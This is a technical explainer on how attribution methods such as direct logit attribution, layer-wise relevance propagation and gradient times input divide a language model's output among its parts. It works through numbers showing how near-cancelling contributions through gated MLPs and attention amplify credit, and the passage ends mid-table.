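# Amplification and sign cancellation when attributing model outputs through gated MLPs and attention

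## How attribution divides an output among a model's parts

Attribution methods divide one output of a neural network among the parts that produced it. For a language model, the output is usually a logit, the raw score the model gives each candidate next token (a word or a piece of one) before a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The parts can be the tokens of the prompt or components inside the model: the token embedding, the attention heads, the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and the single neurons within them. Each part gets a signed number, its credit, which is positive if the part raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Researchers use these numbers to find the few heads that carry out a task, or the words in a prompt that most influenced an answer. They want the numbers to predict the effect of removing a part, a property they call faithfulness.

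Dividing an output is easy where the model adds and harder where it multiplies. A modern language model does a great deal of both.

### The residual stream and the sum behind a logit

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, processes text in a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps one running vector, the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding. Every attention layer and every MLP then computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. So the stream at any depth, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out, is just the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers:

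x = c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ

Here c₀ is the embedding and each other c is what one component added. The heads inside an attention layer count separately. Textbook descriptions join the heads' results end to end and multiply them by one large matrix, but cutting that matrix into one block per head gives the same answer as a plain sum of head outputs.

At the last layer the model normalises the stream and takes its dot product with a vector for each token in the vocabulary, the token's unembedding vector. In many recent models the normalisation divides x by its root mean square, rms(x), and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ. The division is the only step here that is not linear. The usual way round it is to take rms(x) from the actual run and treat it as a constant. The logit of token t then splits exactly:

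logit(t) = Σₖ rₖ, where rₖ = cₖ · wₜ and wₜ = γ ⊙ W_U[t] / rms(x)

W_U[t] is the unembedding vector of t, and ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. rₖ is the contribution of component k, and the procedure is called direct logit attribution. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why instructions to avoid a word can backfire, uses this form, in which the contributions are in logit units and add up, over the embedding and all layers, to the final logit. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) first subtract the vocabulary's average unembedding vector from W_U[t], because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

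Contributions can be positive or negative. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the same identity to the margin between two candidate labels, which is one logit minus the other. It attributes +0.66 to the attention heads in layers 30–35, +0.14 to those in layers 21–29, and −0.11 to the late MLPs, which favour the label that occurred most often and so work against the heads. Each head's term can be divided further. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits it by the position the head drew on, to measure how much of a token's logit came directly from each part of the prompt.

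Direct attribution splits the output exactly, but it credits each contribution entirely to the component that wrote it last. An early MLP may matter only because a head twenty layers later uses its output, and the method then credits the head. According to *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026), direct attribution reveals so little about early layers because it misses these indirect effects. To credit the early MLP or the prompt, a method must also divide the head's credit among the inputs the head used.

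### The share rule, conservation, and gradient times input

The oldest systematic recipe for this comes from image classification. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed to start with the output and pass credit back one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, has since grown into a family of rules, whose users call the credit "relevance". The basic rule is proportional division. Suppose that a unit in the network computed a sum z = r₁ + … + rₙ, and that the unit has already received credit R. Input i then gets

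Rᵢ = (rᵢ / z) · R

In an ordinary layer, rᵢ is the input's value times its weight, xᵢwᵢ. If an input feeds several sums, its credit is the total of its shares from each. If an input's contribution has the opposite sign to the total, its credit has the opposite sign to R.

The fractions rᵢ / z add up to one, so the shares add up to R, a property called conservation. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rule that each neuron must pass to the previous layer exactly as much as it received, so the input scores sum to the output being explained. A bias term breaks conservation slightly. If z includes a constant b, the inputs together receive only R · (1 − b/z), and the rest goes to the bias.

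Conservation alone is a weak requirement, as Bach and colleagues showed with a counterexample. It divides R among the inputs in proportion to the absolute values of their contributions. The shares still add up to R, but every share has the same sign as the output, so the attribution can never identify evidence against the answer.

Gradient times input is a different method with a different origin. It multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input:

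Gᵢ = xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ

One backward pass of the kind used in training delivers all the slopes at once. The formula contains no division by a sum, yet in a purely linear network it gives the same scores as the share rule. A small case shows why. Take inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3 and a linear layer with two outputs:

h₁ = 4x₁ − x₂ = 8 − 3 = 5

h₂ = x₁ + 2x₂ = 2 + 6 = 8

Let the number to explain be y = 2h₁ − h₂ = 10 − 8 = 2.

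The share rule starts with a credit of 2 at y. The contribution of h₁ to y is 10, so h₁ receives (10/2) · 2 = 10, and h₂ receives (−8/2) · 2 = −8. Of the 10 at h₁, x₁ receives (8/5) · 10 = 16 and x₂ receives (−3/5) · 10 = −6. Of the −8 at h₂, x₁ receives (2/8) · (−8) = −2 and x₂ receives (6/8) · (−8) = −6. In total, x₁ has 14 and x₂ has −12, which add up to the original 2, as they should.

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives y = 7x₁ − 4x₂. The slopes are 7 and −4, so the gradient-times-input scores are 7 · 2 = 14 for x₁ and −4 · 3 = −12 for x₂.

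The agreement holds for other numbers too. The credit at h₁ was 10, which is the slope of y with respect to h₁ (2) times the value of h₁ (5). When the share rule divides by 5, it cancels the value of h₁ and leaves a product of slopes and inputs. This cancellation depends on the credit at each sum being a slope times that sum. That may not hold if a method uses some other rule for a nonlinear step in between, and the division by z then affects the scores.

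### MLPs and attention heads as sums

An ordinary transformer MLP, of the kind in GPT-2, multiplies the normalised stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear activation function φ to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. Written neuron by neuron it is a sum:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ φ(aᵢ) oᵢ, where aᵢ = uᵢ · x

Each neuron has an input vector uᵢ and an output vector oᵢ. Its pre-activation aᵢ is the dot product of uᵢ with the MLP's input. The neuron adds φ(aᵢ)oᵢ to the residual stream, where φ is the activation function.

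Most recent open models use a gated MLP instead. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced several, among them SwiGLU, which Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, single out as the variant that modern language models have widely adopted as their default. A SwiGLU neuron takes two dot products with the stream, one with a gate vector gᵢ and one with an "up" vector uᵢ, and multiplies them after passing the gate side through the function SiLU (also known as Swish):

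SwiGLU-MLP(x) = Σᵢ SiLU(gᵢ · x) · (uᵢ · x) · oᵢ

This is still a sum over neurons, so each neuron's contribution to a logit is as well defined as before. Attributing a neuron's activation to the input x is harder, because the activation is a product of two factors that both depend on x. The share rule divides sums, so splitting credit between the factors of a product requires a separate rule.

An attention head moves information between positions. At position q it scores every position s that it may look at, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up transformed copies of the stream vectors at those positions:

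head(q) = Σₛ α(q,s) · xₛ W_V W_O

α(q,s) = softmax over s of (x_q W_Q) · (xₛ W_K) / √d

The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V produce the query, key and value vectors, W_O maps the result back to the width of the stream, and d is the width of a single head. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to position, which changes the weights but not the form of the sum. The weights α are positive and add up to one, so a position's contribution is negative only when its value vector points against the target direction.

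Chen and colleagues stress how similar these formulas are. A head and an ordinary MLP both compute a weighted sum of vectors, with weights that depend on the stream. The MLP's vectors are fixed parameters, the oᵢ, while the head computes its vectors, called values, from each text.

### What counts as a gate

In this literature, a "gate" is a factor computed from the input that scales another signal.

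The least visible gate is inside the activation function. SiLU(a) equals a · σ(a), where σ is the sigmoid, and GELU(a) equals a · Φ(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Both σ and Φ rise smoothly from 0 to 1, so each activation function multiplies its input by a factor near 1 for large positive a and near 0 for large negative a. The older ReLU, max(0, a), multiplies its input by exactly 1 or 0.

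In a gated MLP, the whole gate branch, SiLU(gᵢ · x), gates the up projection uᵢ · x. SiLU contains its own sigmoid factor, so a SwiGLU neuron has one gate nested in another. In an attention head, the attention weight α(q,s) scales the value vector from position s.

Some recent models add one more. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared some thirty ways of putting gates into attention layers, on models of up to 15 billion parameters, and got the best results from a sigmoid applied to each head's weighted sum of values just before the output matrix W_O:

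Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(X W_θ)

Y is the weighted sum, X is the normalised stream at the same position, and W_θ is a learned matrix. The gate can be one number per head or one number per channel of each head. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the per-channel version lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 6.026 to 5.761, and the per-head version lowered it to 5.792 with under 2 million extra parameters. The gate also reduced the average share of attention that heads placed on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

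Qiu and colleagues report that the Qwen3-Next models use this design, and the machine-learning writer Raschka also lists Qwen3-Coder-Next and Qwen3.5. In attribution, the gate multiplies every path through a head by one more factor. A per-head gate multiplies all the source positions' contributions by the same number, so their shares within the head don't change. A per-channel gate can change the shares, because it may shrink the channels that carry much of one position's contribution.

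| Gate | Formula | What it scales | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor inside an activation | σ(a) in SiLU, Φ(a) in GELU | the neuron's own pre-activation a | 0 to 1 |
| Gate branch of a SwiGLU neuron | SiLU(g · x) | the up projection u · x | from about −0.28, no upper limit |
| Attention weight | α(q,s) | the value vector from position s | 0 to 1, adding up to 1 over s |
| Attention output gate | σ(X W_θ) | the head's weighted sum of values | 0 to 1 |

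If an attribution method freezes a gate at its value from the forward pass, the gate becomes a constant and the computation around it becomes linear. Chen and colleagues build their whole procedure on this. However, a frozen gate receives no share of the attribution, even though its value also depended on the input.

### Why a gated neuron can write with either sign

The gate branch of a SwiGLU neuron is the only entry in the table that can be negative, but it is a minor source of sign changes. The major source is the up projection, which can take any value.

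A ReLU neuron either adds its output vector to the residual stream or adds nothing, so its direct contribution to a given logit, when nonzero, always has the same sign, fixed by the weights. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain why this fails for gated neurons. When the gate projection g · x is strongly positive, the neuron adds its output vector if the up projection u · x is strongly positive and subtracts it if u · x is strongly negative. The same neuron can therefore raise a token's logit in one context and lower it in another. For example, if g · x = 2, the gate branch equals 1.76, so an up projection of 1.5 gives an activation of about +2.6 and an up projection of −1.5 gives about −2.6.

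The sign can also flip because SiLU is slightly negative for negative inputs. At g · x = −0.5 the gate branch is about −0.19, so an up projection of 1.5 produces −0.28, which has the opposite sign from the open-gate output and about a tenth of its size. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which this negative range clearly mattered, although people often ignore it and treat SiLU as a smooth ReLU.

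They also compared the vectors each neuron reads with the vector it writes, in 12 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo, Qwen and Yi families. When its gate is open, a neuron strengthens a direction already present in the stream if its up and output vectors point the same way, and removes some of it if they point in opposite ways. In all 12 models, the median similarity between these two vectors was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones, so late neurons tend to remove what the stream already holds. The comparison used weights rather than activity on particular prompts, but it suggests that opposing contributions are part of how these models normally work.

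### Large terms, small sums

Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and neurons clear space in the residual stream by writing the negative of what earlier components wrote. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites a measurement from a trained four-layer transformer in which later components removed about ninety percent of one head's output. Direct attribution would give that head a large score and the components that removed its output large scores of the opposite sign, even though little of that output remains at the end.

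The study behind that measurement offered no corrected score and recommended using activation patching alongside direct attribution. Activation patching replaces one internal activation, often with its value from a different prompt, and measures how the output changes. Researchers use it as a causal check on attribution scores because the change includes everything later layers do with the replaced value, but this requires a separate forward pass for every component they test.

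Any method that passes credit back in shares needs such checks because a signed sum can be small even when its terms are large. In the small linear example above, contributions of 10 and −8 summed to an output of 2, so the amplification factor (the sum of the absolute contributions divided by the absolute value of their signed sum) was 9. Dividing by 2 did no harm there because the credit being divided was also 2.

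## How near-cancellation amplifies credit and noise

Dividing by a small sum inflates credit when the credit being divided does not shrink along with the sum. Bach and colleagues warned in the paper that introduced LRP that when the sum at a unit is small, the credit passed to its inputs "can take unbounded values". Later descriptions of LRP repeat the warning. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which describes software for computing attributions, explains that large positive and negative contributions cancel in the sum, which magnifies the credit in the layer before.

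### The amplification factor

In symbols, the amplification factor of contributions r₁, …, rₙ with sum z is

A = (|r₁| + … + |rₙ|) / |z|

The factor A equals 1 when all contributions have the same sign and grows without limit as they approach complete cancellation. The share rule gives input i a fraction rᵢ / z of the credit arriving at the sum, so the absolute values of the credit passed back add up to A for each unit that arrives. Inputs whose contributions have the same sign as the sum receive (A + 1)/2 units in total, and those whose contributions have the opposite sign receive −(A − 1)/2.

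| Size of opposing contributions relative to supporting ones | A | Total of positive shares | Total of negative shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 90% | 19 | 10 | −9 |
| 99% | 199 | 100 | −99 |

Moderate cancellation at a single sum is therefore fairly harmless. The shares become hard to trust only when the positive and negative contributions are nearly equal in size.

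Numerical analysts call this ratio the condition number of a sum. A condition number measures how much a calculation magnifies small relative errors in its inputs. Blanchard, Higham and Mary (2020), in *A Class of Fast and Accurate Summation Algorithms*, define it for a sum as the largest relative change in the sum when each term changes by at most a fraction ε of its own size, divided by ε, in the limit as ε goes to zero. The sum changes most when every term moves upward by the full fraction ε of its size, which raises the sum by ε · Σ|rᵢ|. Dividing by |z| and by ε gives A. Ogita, Rump and Oishi (2005), in *Accurate Sum and Dot Product*, give the same formula.

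At A = 199, errors of 1% in the contributions can change the sum by 199%, enough to reverse its sign. Johnson (2019) applies this to rounding in *Notes on the accuracy of naive summation*, an MIT course handout. When a computer adds n numbers one after another, the relative error of the result is at most roughly n times the machine's precision times A. If no term is negative, A is 1, so the bound is roughly n times the machine's precision.

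Algorithms developed by Ogita and colleagues can reduce the rounding error by adding numbers as accurately as if the computer worked in at least twice its actual precision. But as Blanchard and colleagues point out, A depends on the data and not on the algorithm, so it still magnifies any error already in the contributions. In attribution, those errors are usually much larger than rounding errors. They include the effect of rephrasing a prompt and the error from treating a normalisation as constant.

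### Contributions of +10 and −9.9

Suppose a unit adds two contributions, +10 and −9.9, and receives a credit of 1. The sum is 0.1, so the share rule assigns the inputs credits of +100 and −99. The next table keeps the received credit at 1 and changes only the positive contribution.

| Contributions | Sum | Credit to the two inputs | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 and −9.9 | 0.1 | +100 and −99 | 199 |
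| +10.05 and −9.9 | 0.15 | +67 and −66 | 133 |
| +9.85 and −9.9 | −0.05 | −197 and +198 | 395 |

Raising the +10 by 0.5% shrinks both credits by a third. Lowering it by 1.5% makes the sum negative and flips the sign of both credits, so the input that appeared to strongly support the output now appears to count strongly against it. At exactly +9.9, the sum is zero and the credits are undefined.

In the second row, the positive input also receives less credit than before even though it contributes more, because its contribution rose by 0.5% while the sum in the denominator rose by 50%. In general, the slope of an input's share with respect to its own contribution is (z − rᵢ)/z². As z shrinks, the shares grow as 1/z but their sensitivity grows as 1/z², so the scores become unreliable faster than they become large.

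Rounding in how a computer stores numbers can also change the credits. Half precision, a common 16-bit format, rounds 9.9 to about 9.8984. The sum is then 0.1016, and the credits are +98.5 and −97.5. Rounding one contribution by less than 0.02% has changed the credits by about 1.5%.

The two credits still add up to 1 in every row, so all of these results pass a conservation check. The check confirms that the division lost no credit, but it doesn't limit how much positive and negative credit the division creates in equal amounts. If a researcher then ranks all components by absolute credit, these two inputs will probably rank first, ahead of components whose credit passed only through sums without cancellation.

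### Compounding over layers

Attribution through a deep network divides credit again at every layer. Suppose a credit of 1 arrives at a sum with amplification factor A₁. The absolute values of the credits its inputs receive add up to A₁. If each of those inputs is itself a sum with factor A₂, the absolute total at the layer below is A₁ · A₂, and after many layers it is the product of all the factors. Even a factor of 3 at each of 12 layers increases the absolute total to 3¹² = 531,441, while the signed total is still 1.

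This product is an upper limit. A unit often receives credit from several units above it, and pieces of credit with opposite signs partly cancel when the method adds them. The sum is then a small difference between large numbers, so it is no more reliable than the pieces.

Chen and colleagues encountered this problem in UNPACK, their procedure for tracing credit backward through attention heads and MLPs. UNPACK divides credit at least twice at each component, first among source positions or neurons, then among the earlier components that caused the model to select them. They report that the amplification compounds over many such steps, until a few paths have scores far larger than the size of the logit could justify.

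Their standard version therefore limits how small a denominator may become, but they also removed the limit in a test on ten prompts with GPT-2 small. Each prompt names two people, repeats one of the names, and stops where the other name should follow. When they attributed the logit of the repeated name, measured relative to the other name, the first mention of the repeated name received −34.0% of all positive credit without the limit and +15.1% with it. When they attributed the logit of the correct name, that name's own position outscored the second mention of the repeated name on all ten prompts with the limit but on only five without it. Ten prompts are too few for the exact figures to mean much, but the change of sign resembles the one in the two-term example.

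### An estimate of the typical size

The figures that follow are an original calculation, not a published measurement, and they rest on an idealisation. Assume that the n contributions to a sum are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The average absolute value of such a draw is s√(2/π), so for large n

|r₁| + … + |rₙ| ≈ n · s · √(2/π)

The signed sum is also normally distributed, with standard deviation s√n. Its absolute value is therefore s√n · |Z|, where Z is a standard normal variable. Dividing one by the other removes s:

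A ≈ √(2n/π) / |Z|

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. With the embedding, that makes 157 components. Since √(2 · 157/π) is about 10, A is about 10/|Z|. The median of |Z| is 0.674, so the median of A is about 15. A exceeds 100 when |Z| is below 0.1, which happens for about 8% of sums, and it exceeds 1,000 for about 0.8%. The distribution of A has such a heavy tail that its mean is infinite, so a few extreme sums would dominate any average over many.

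Because A grows with √n, the problem should get worse in bigger models. By the same count, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,057 components. The median of A is about 38 for a model of that size, and A exceeds 100 for a fifth of sums.

Real contributions are not independent, and their mean need not be zero. Even a small shared tendency in one direction greatly reduces A. If the contributions had a mean of half their standard deviation, A for 157 components would be only about 1.8, because the sum would almost never come near zero. The logit of a token that a model predicts with confidence may well be like this, since many components push it up. Components that erase what earlier ones wrote raise A. In the four-layer transformer in which later components removed about ninety percent of one head's output, the opposing terms were in a ratio of about 10 to −9, which alone gives a factor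 of 19. The Gaussian estimate is best read as a rough guide to sums whose terms have no common direction, for which factors above 10 would be ordinary.

### When the small denominator cancels

A large amplification factor does not always lead to large credits. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) states that LRP credit becomes very large when a denominator comes close to zero. It also states that in a network with piecewise-linear activations, such as ReLU, LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input. This seems to contradict the first point, because gradient times input contains no such denominator.

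Regrouping the share rule removes the contradiction:

Rᵢ = (rᵢ / z) · R = rᵢ · (R / z)

The ratio R / z has to stay moderate. If the arriving credit R is proportional to the sum z, so that R = g · z for some number g, then z cancels and Rᵢ = g · rᵢ. The credits Rᵢ are then as stable as g and the contributions rᵢ.

Under this condition, the scores in the earlier example hardly change, even though the amplification factor is above 100 in all three cases below. The output is y = 3z, with z = 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 as before. A credit of 0.3 therefore arrives at z, and the inputs receive 100 · 0.3 = 30 and −99 · 0.3 = −29.7. If the +10 rises to 10.05, the shares fall to 67 and −66, but the arriving credit rises to 0.45, so the inputs receive 30.15 and −29.7. If it drops to 9.85, the shares change sign, but so does the arriving credit, which is now −0.15, and the inputs receive 29.55 and −29.7.

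The small linear network with inputs 2 and 3 behaved the same way, because the credit at each hidden sum was a slope times that sum. This holds at every layer of a linear network, so the layers' amplification factors do not compound, however large they are.

Gradient times input meets the condition at every sum in any differentiable network. It assigns an internal sum the credit z · ∂y/∂z, so g is the slope of the output with respect to that sum. Direct logit attribution is safe for the same reason, since it reports the contributions unchanged. This holds only while the scores stay in the units of the output. Expressed as percentages of y = 0.3, scores of 30 and −29.7 become +10,000% and −9,900%, because the conversion divides by the small sum.

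Gradient times input can still be noisy, for reasons unrelated to this division. *SmoothLRP* (Raulf, Däubener and colleagues, 2021) mentions that this method is equivalent to the basic LRP rule and treats noisy gradients as an established problem, citing earlier work. In a ReLU network, for example, when a neuron switches on or off, the slope of every path through it changes. A small change in the input can switch many neurons at once and alter many scores, even if no sum is close to zero.

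### What breaks the proportionality

Proportionality fails if a unit's output does not go to zero when its sum does. Suppose the unit computes φ(z) and the method passes all the credit at φ(z) back to z. If that credit is proportional to φ(z), the credit for each contribution to z scales with φ(z)/z. For tanh, this ratio approaches 1 as z shrinks. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, so its ratio grows without limit. With contributions of +10 and −9.9, and credit equal to φ(z) at the output, tanh gives credits of +9.97 and −9.87, while the sigmoid gives +52.5 and −52.0. Bach and colleagues justified the share rule for functions with φ(0) = 0 and named tanh and ReLU as examples. SiLU and GELU also pass through zero, but the softmax in attention assigns a positive weight to a score of zero.

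Biases break the proportionality if a method leaves them out of the denominator. Let S be the sum of the inputs' contributions and b the bias, and let an active ReLU unit pass on S + b. The credit arriving at it is g · (S + b). A method that divides by S + b gives each input g · rᵢ, which is stable, and leaves the rest to the bias. A method that divides by S alone does conserve credit among the inputs, and gives each of them

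Rᵢ = g · rᵢ · (1 + b/S)

The amplification grows without bound as S approaches zero. With contributions of +10 and −9.9, a bias of 0.5 and g = 1, the inputs receive +60 and −59.4. In this case, requiring strict conservation causes the amplification.

A bias can also nearly cancel the inputs' contributions. Suppose the inputs contribute +10 in total, the bias is −9.9, and the credit to distribute is 1 regardless of their sum. Dividing each contribution by the full sum of 0.1 gives the inputs a credit of 100 and the bias −99. Bach and colleagues describe a bias as absorbing or injecting credit, and here it injects 99 units. A conservation check on the inputs alone would catch this, because their credit adds up to 100 instead of 1.

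Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, blame small denominators for the poor results of the basic rule. Their formula leaves the bias out of the denominator, so the relevance scores can become very large even in a ReLU network. They trained a network of three dense layers on images of handwritten digits with an uneven grey background. It reached 91% accuracy on validation data, but the pixels that the rule ranked highest did not seem particularly relevant to the digit. They called the results on VGG16, a deep image classifier with ReLU activations, "quite disappointing". However, they judged the maps by eye, and noisy gradients could produce similar maps, so the experiments don't settle how much of the problem comes from the division.

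Proportionality also fails when a rule assigns credit by something other than the sum's effect on the output. In attention, UNPACK credits a source position for how much its value vector helped the output. It then divides part of this credit among earlier components in proportion to their contributions to the attention score between that position and the one attending to it. The credit does not shrink when the score is near zero. Zero has no special meaning for an attention score, because adding the same constant to all the scores at a position leaves the attention weights unchanged. A score of 0.1 that is the sum of +10 and −9.9 can therefore receive substantial credit, which is then multiplied by shares of +100 and −99.

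*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) compares several LRP rules for dividing credit at products in LSTMs, recurrent networks that also multiply signals by gates. On a toy task, none of the rules needed a stabilising constant in the denominator. On sentiment analysis, a constant of 0.001 was enough for all of them except LRP-prop, which became numerically stable only at 0.2, after three smaller values had failed. The rule for products thus affected stability even though the network and its forward pass, including all the sums, were identical.

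### Real effects that nearly cancel

Opposing effects can also make a score too small, even without a small denominator. Suppose a token raises the output by 10 through one mechanism in the model and lowers it by 9.9 through another. A method that adds the two effects gives the token a score of 0.1, which is correct as a net effect but makes the token look irrelevant.

In the test prompts of Chen and colleagues, the second mention of a repeated name has two opposing effects on that name's logit in GPT-2 small. The model tends to copy names it has seen, which raises the logit, while a group of heads identified in earlier research detects the repetition and suppresses the name. The repeated name received a score of only +7.3 for its own logit. In 100 control prompts with three different names, the name in the same position received +23.9 for its own logit, where only copying was at work, and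 +8.7 for the logit of a different name, which it was not expected to raise. By this score alone, the token that triggers the suppression looks no more important than an unrelated one.

*Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019) reports a similar effect in image classification, with an LRP rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately. The same parts of an object received both large positive and large negative credit. Much of it cancelled, leaving isolated positive and negative spots close together. These opposing credits may reflect real opposing effects in the classifier, but they may also come from the rule itself.

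A small perturbation helps distinguish the two problems. If a token's real effects are +10 and −9.9, increasing the positive effect by 0.05 changes the net score by 0.05. If the share rule divides a fixed credit of 1 between contributions of +10 and −9.9, the same increase changes each score by 33. Limiting large scores can reduce the amplification, but it cannot recover effects that cancelled within a single score. Finding those effects requires blocking one mechanism at a time and measuring the change in the output.

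## Passing credit through a gated MLP neuron

A SwiGLU neuron computes SiLU(a) · v, where the gate input a and the up value v are each a sum of contributions from many components. To credit those components, an attribution method must divide the neuron's credit between SiLU(a) and v, then pass the gate's share back through SiLU to a. Small denominators are harmless when the credit given to a sum is proportional to the sum, and a poor choice at either step breaks that proportionality. Passing credit through the activation function is the simpler step, and ordinary MLPs require it too.

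### From f(z) back to z

An activation function has only one input, so a method can pass all the credit at f(z) back to z. LRP users call this the identity rule. If the arriving credit is proportional to f(z), the credit of each contribution to z scales with f(z)/z. This ratio stays bounded near z = 0 for tanh but not for the sigmoid. It stays bounded for any f with f(0) = 0 and a finite slope at zero.

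| Function | f(0) | f(z)/z at z = −2 | at −0.01 | at 0.01 | at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GELU | 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| SiLU | 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| tanh | 0 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| sigmoid | 0.5 | −0.06 | −49.75 | 50.25 | 0.44 |

Of the sigmoid, SiLU and GELU, only the sigmoid makes the scores unstable near z = 0. Its ratio, σ(z)/z, jumps from about −50 to about +50 as z crosses zero, so a tiny change in z can flip the sign of every score. SiLU and GELU multiply similar curves by z, and dividing by z cancels that factor. For SiLU the ratio is σ(z), so the identity rule gives the same scores as freezing σ(z) at its value from the forward pass.

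The gate of a SwiGLU neuron is therefore safe at this step, but bare sigmoid gates are unsafe if a method sends credit back into them. These include the gates of LSTMs, the gate of the original gated linear unit, and the output gate that Qiu and colleagues added to attention. Jantsch and colleagues point out that softmax has the same problem.

The ratio f(z)/z is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point (z, f(z)), while an ordinary gradient uses f′(z), the slope of the curve at that point. The two agree for ReLU but differ for SiLU. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) works out the case z = 1, where SiLU(z) is 0.731 but slope times input gives 0.928, which is 27% more credit than the output. Below z = −1.28, the slope of SiLU is negative while the ratio is still positive, so the two methods assign credit with opposite signs. Neither method is simply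 wrong, because the ratio gives the average effect per unit of moving z to zero, and the slope gives the effect of a very small change.

### Replacing the divisions with a modified gradient

A program does not have to carry out all of the share rule's divisions. LXT's *How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?*, a page in the documentation of a software library that applies LRP to transformers, derives a shortcut for an MLP with two weight matrices and a SiLU between them:

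x₂ = W₁x₁, x₃ = SiLU(x₂), z = W₂x₃

Standard LRP goes backward through this block in three steps. At W₂ it divides the credit by z plus a tiny constant ε, applies the transposed weights, and multiplies by x₃. At SiLU it changes nothing. At W₁ it divides by x₂ plus ε, applies the transposed weights, and multiplies by x₁. In one line this is

R(x₁) = x₁ ⊙ W₁ᵀ [ SiLU(x₂)/(x₂ + ε) ⊙ W₂ᵀ ( R(z)/(z + ε) ) ]

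Suppose the credit to distribute is the value of one output, zᵢ. Then R(z)/z is 1 for that output and 0 for all others. An ordinary backward pass also applies W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀ, so the whole expression is the input times a gradient, except that the ratio SiLU(x₂)/x₂ replaces SiLU's slope.

A programmer can therefore define a version of SiLU that has the usual output but returns the ratio in the backward pass. With similar changes to attention and normalisation, one backward pass and one multiplication by the input produce all the scores. LXT credits this approach to Arras and colleagues (2025).

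The shortcut gives the same scores as the long procedure, apart from the effect of ε, because the sums in the denominators cancel. It also avoids the rounding errors that come from dividing by a tiny number and then multiplying by it.

The example code still contains one division, SiLU(x)/(x + 10⁻¹⁰), which is accurate unless x is extremely close to zero. At x = 0, the code returns 0 instead of the correct limit, 0.5. In half precision, 10⁻¹⁰ rounds to zero, so the calculation at x = 0 becomes 0/0. Computing σ(x) directly gives the same ratio without dividing by x. LXT's example has no up branch, so a gated MLP needs a further rule for the product of its gate and up branches.

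### Why gradients count a product twice

A SwiGLU neuron with a gate input of 2 and an up value of 3 has an activation of SiLU(2) · 3 = 1.76 · 3 = 5.28. Gradient times input assigns 3 · 1.76 = 5.28 of credit to the up value. The slope of SiLU at 2 is 1.09, so the gate input gets 2 · 1.09 · 3 = 6.54. Together they receive 11.83, more than twice the activation.

Most of the excess comes from the product. Mehri and colleagues prove a general version of this result for functions they call FullGrad-complete, meaning that the sum of every input and bias times its gradient equals the function's output. This is conservation with the biases included. The product of two such functions is not FullGrad-complete, because its scores add up to exactly twice its output. The proof uses the product rule, which gives one term for each factor. Each term, when multiplied by the inputs and biases and summed, already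 equals the full output.

A classical theorem of Euler's gives the same result from another side. If multiplying the input by t multiplies a function's output by tᵏ, the gradient-times-input scores add up to k times the output. For a linear map without biases, k is 1. For a product of two such maps, k is 2. In the SwiGLU neuron the sigmoid inside SiLU adds a little more, and the total is the activation times

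2 + a · (1 − σ(a))

The extra term never exceeds 0.28 when the gate is open, but it can be large and negative when the gate is closed. At a = −2.2 the scores sum to zero, and at a = −3 their sum has the opposite sign to the activation, though the activation is small there.

For the normalisation before the MLP, k is 0, because doubling the stream leaves x / rms(x) unchanged. For LayerNorm, an older normalisation that also subtracts the mean, Mehri and colleagues prove the corresponding result, that the total goes to zero as the small constant under the square root does. So if a method takes plain gradients all the way back to the stream before the normalisation, the scores for the entire MLP add up to about zero, and the doubling of credit doesn't show up. If the method treats rms(x) as a constant, the doubling appears and compounds, so credit that passes backward through ten gated MLPs in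 turn comes out about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times too large, even without cancellation or a small denominator.

### Ways to split the product

To restore conservation, a method has to give the two factors shares that add up to 1. It can freeze the gate so that the up value receives all the credit, give each factor half, or use any other fixed weights that add up to 1. Mehri and colleagues prove that all such weights restore completeness if both factors were complete beforehand, and that if only one factor is complete, freezing the other restores it.

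Another option is to apply the share rule to the two factors as if the neuron added them. The next table compares the rules on two neurons, both with a gate input of 2. One has an up value of 3 and an activation of 5.28, and the other has an up value of −1.70 and an activation of −2.99.

| Rule | Gate, v = 3 | Up, v = 3 | Gate, v = −1.70 | Up, v = −1.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6.54 | 5.28 | −3.71 | −2.99 |
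| Freeze the gate | 0 | 5.28 | 0 | −2.99 |
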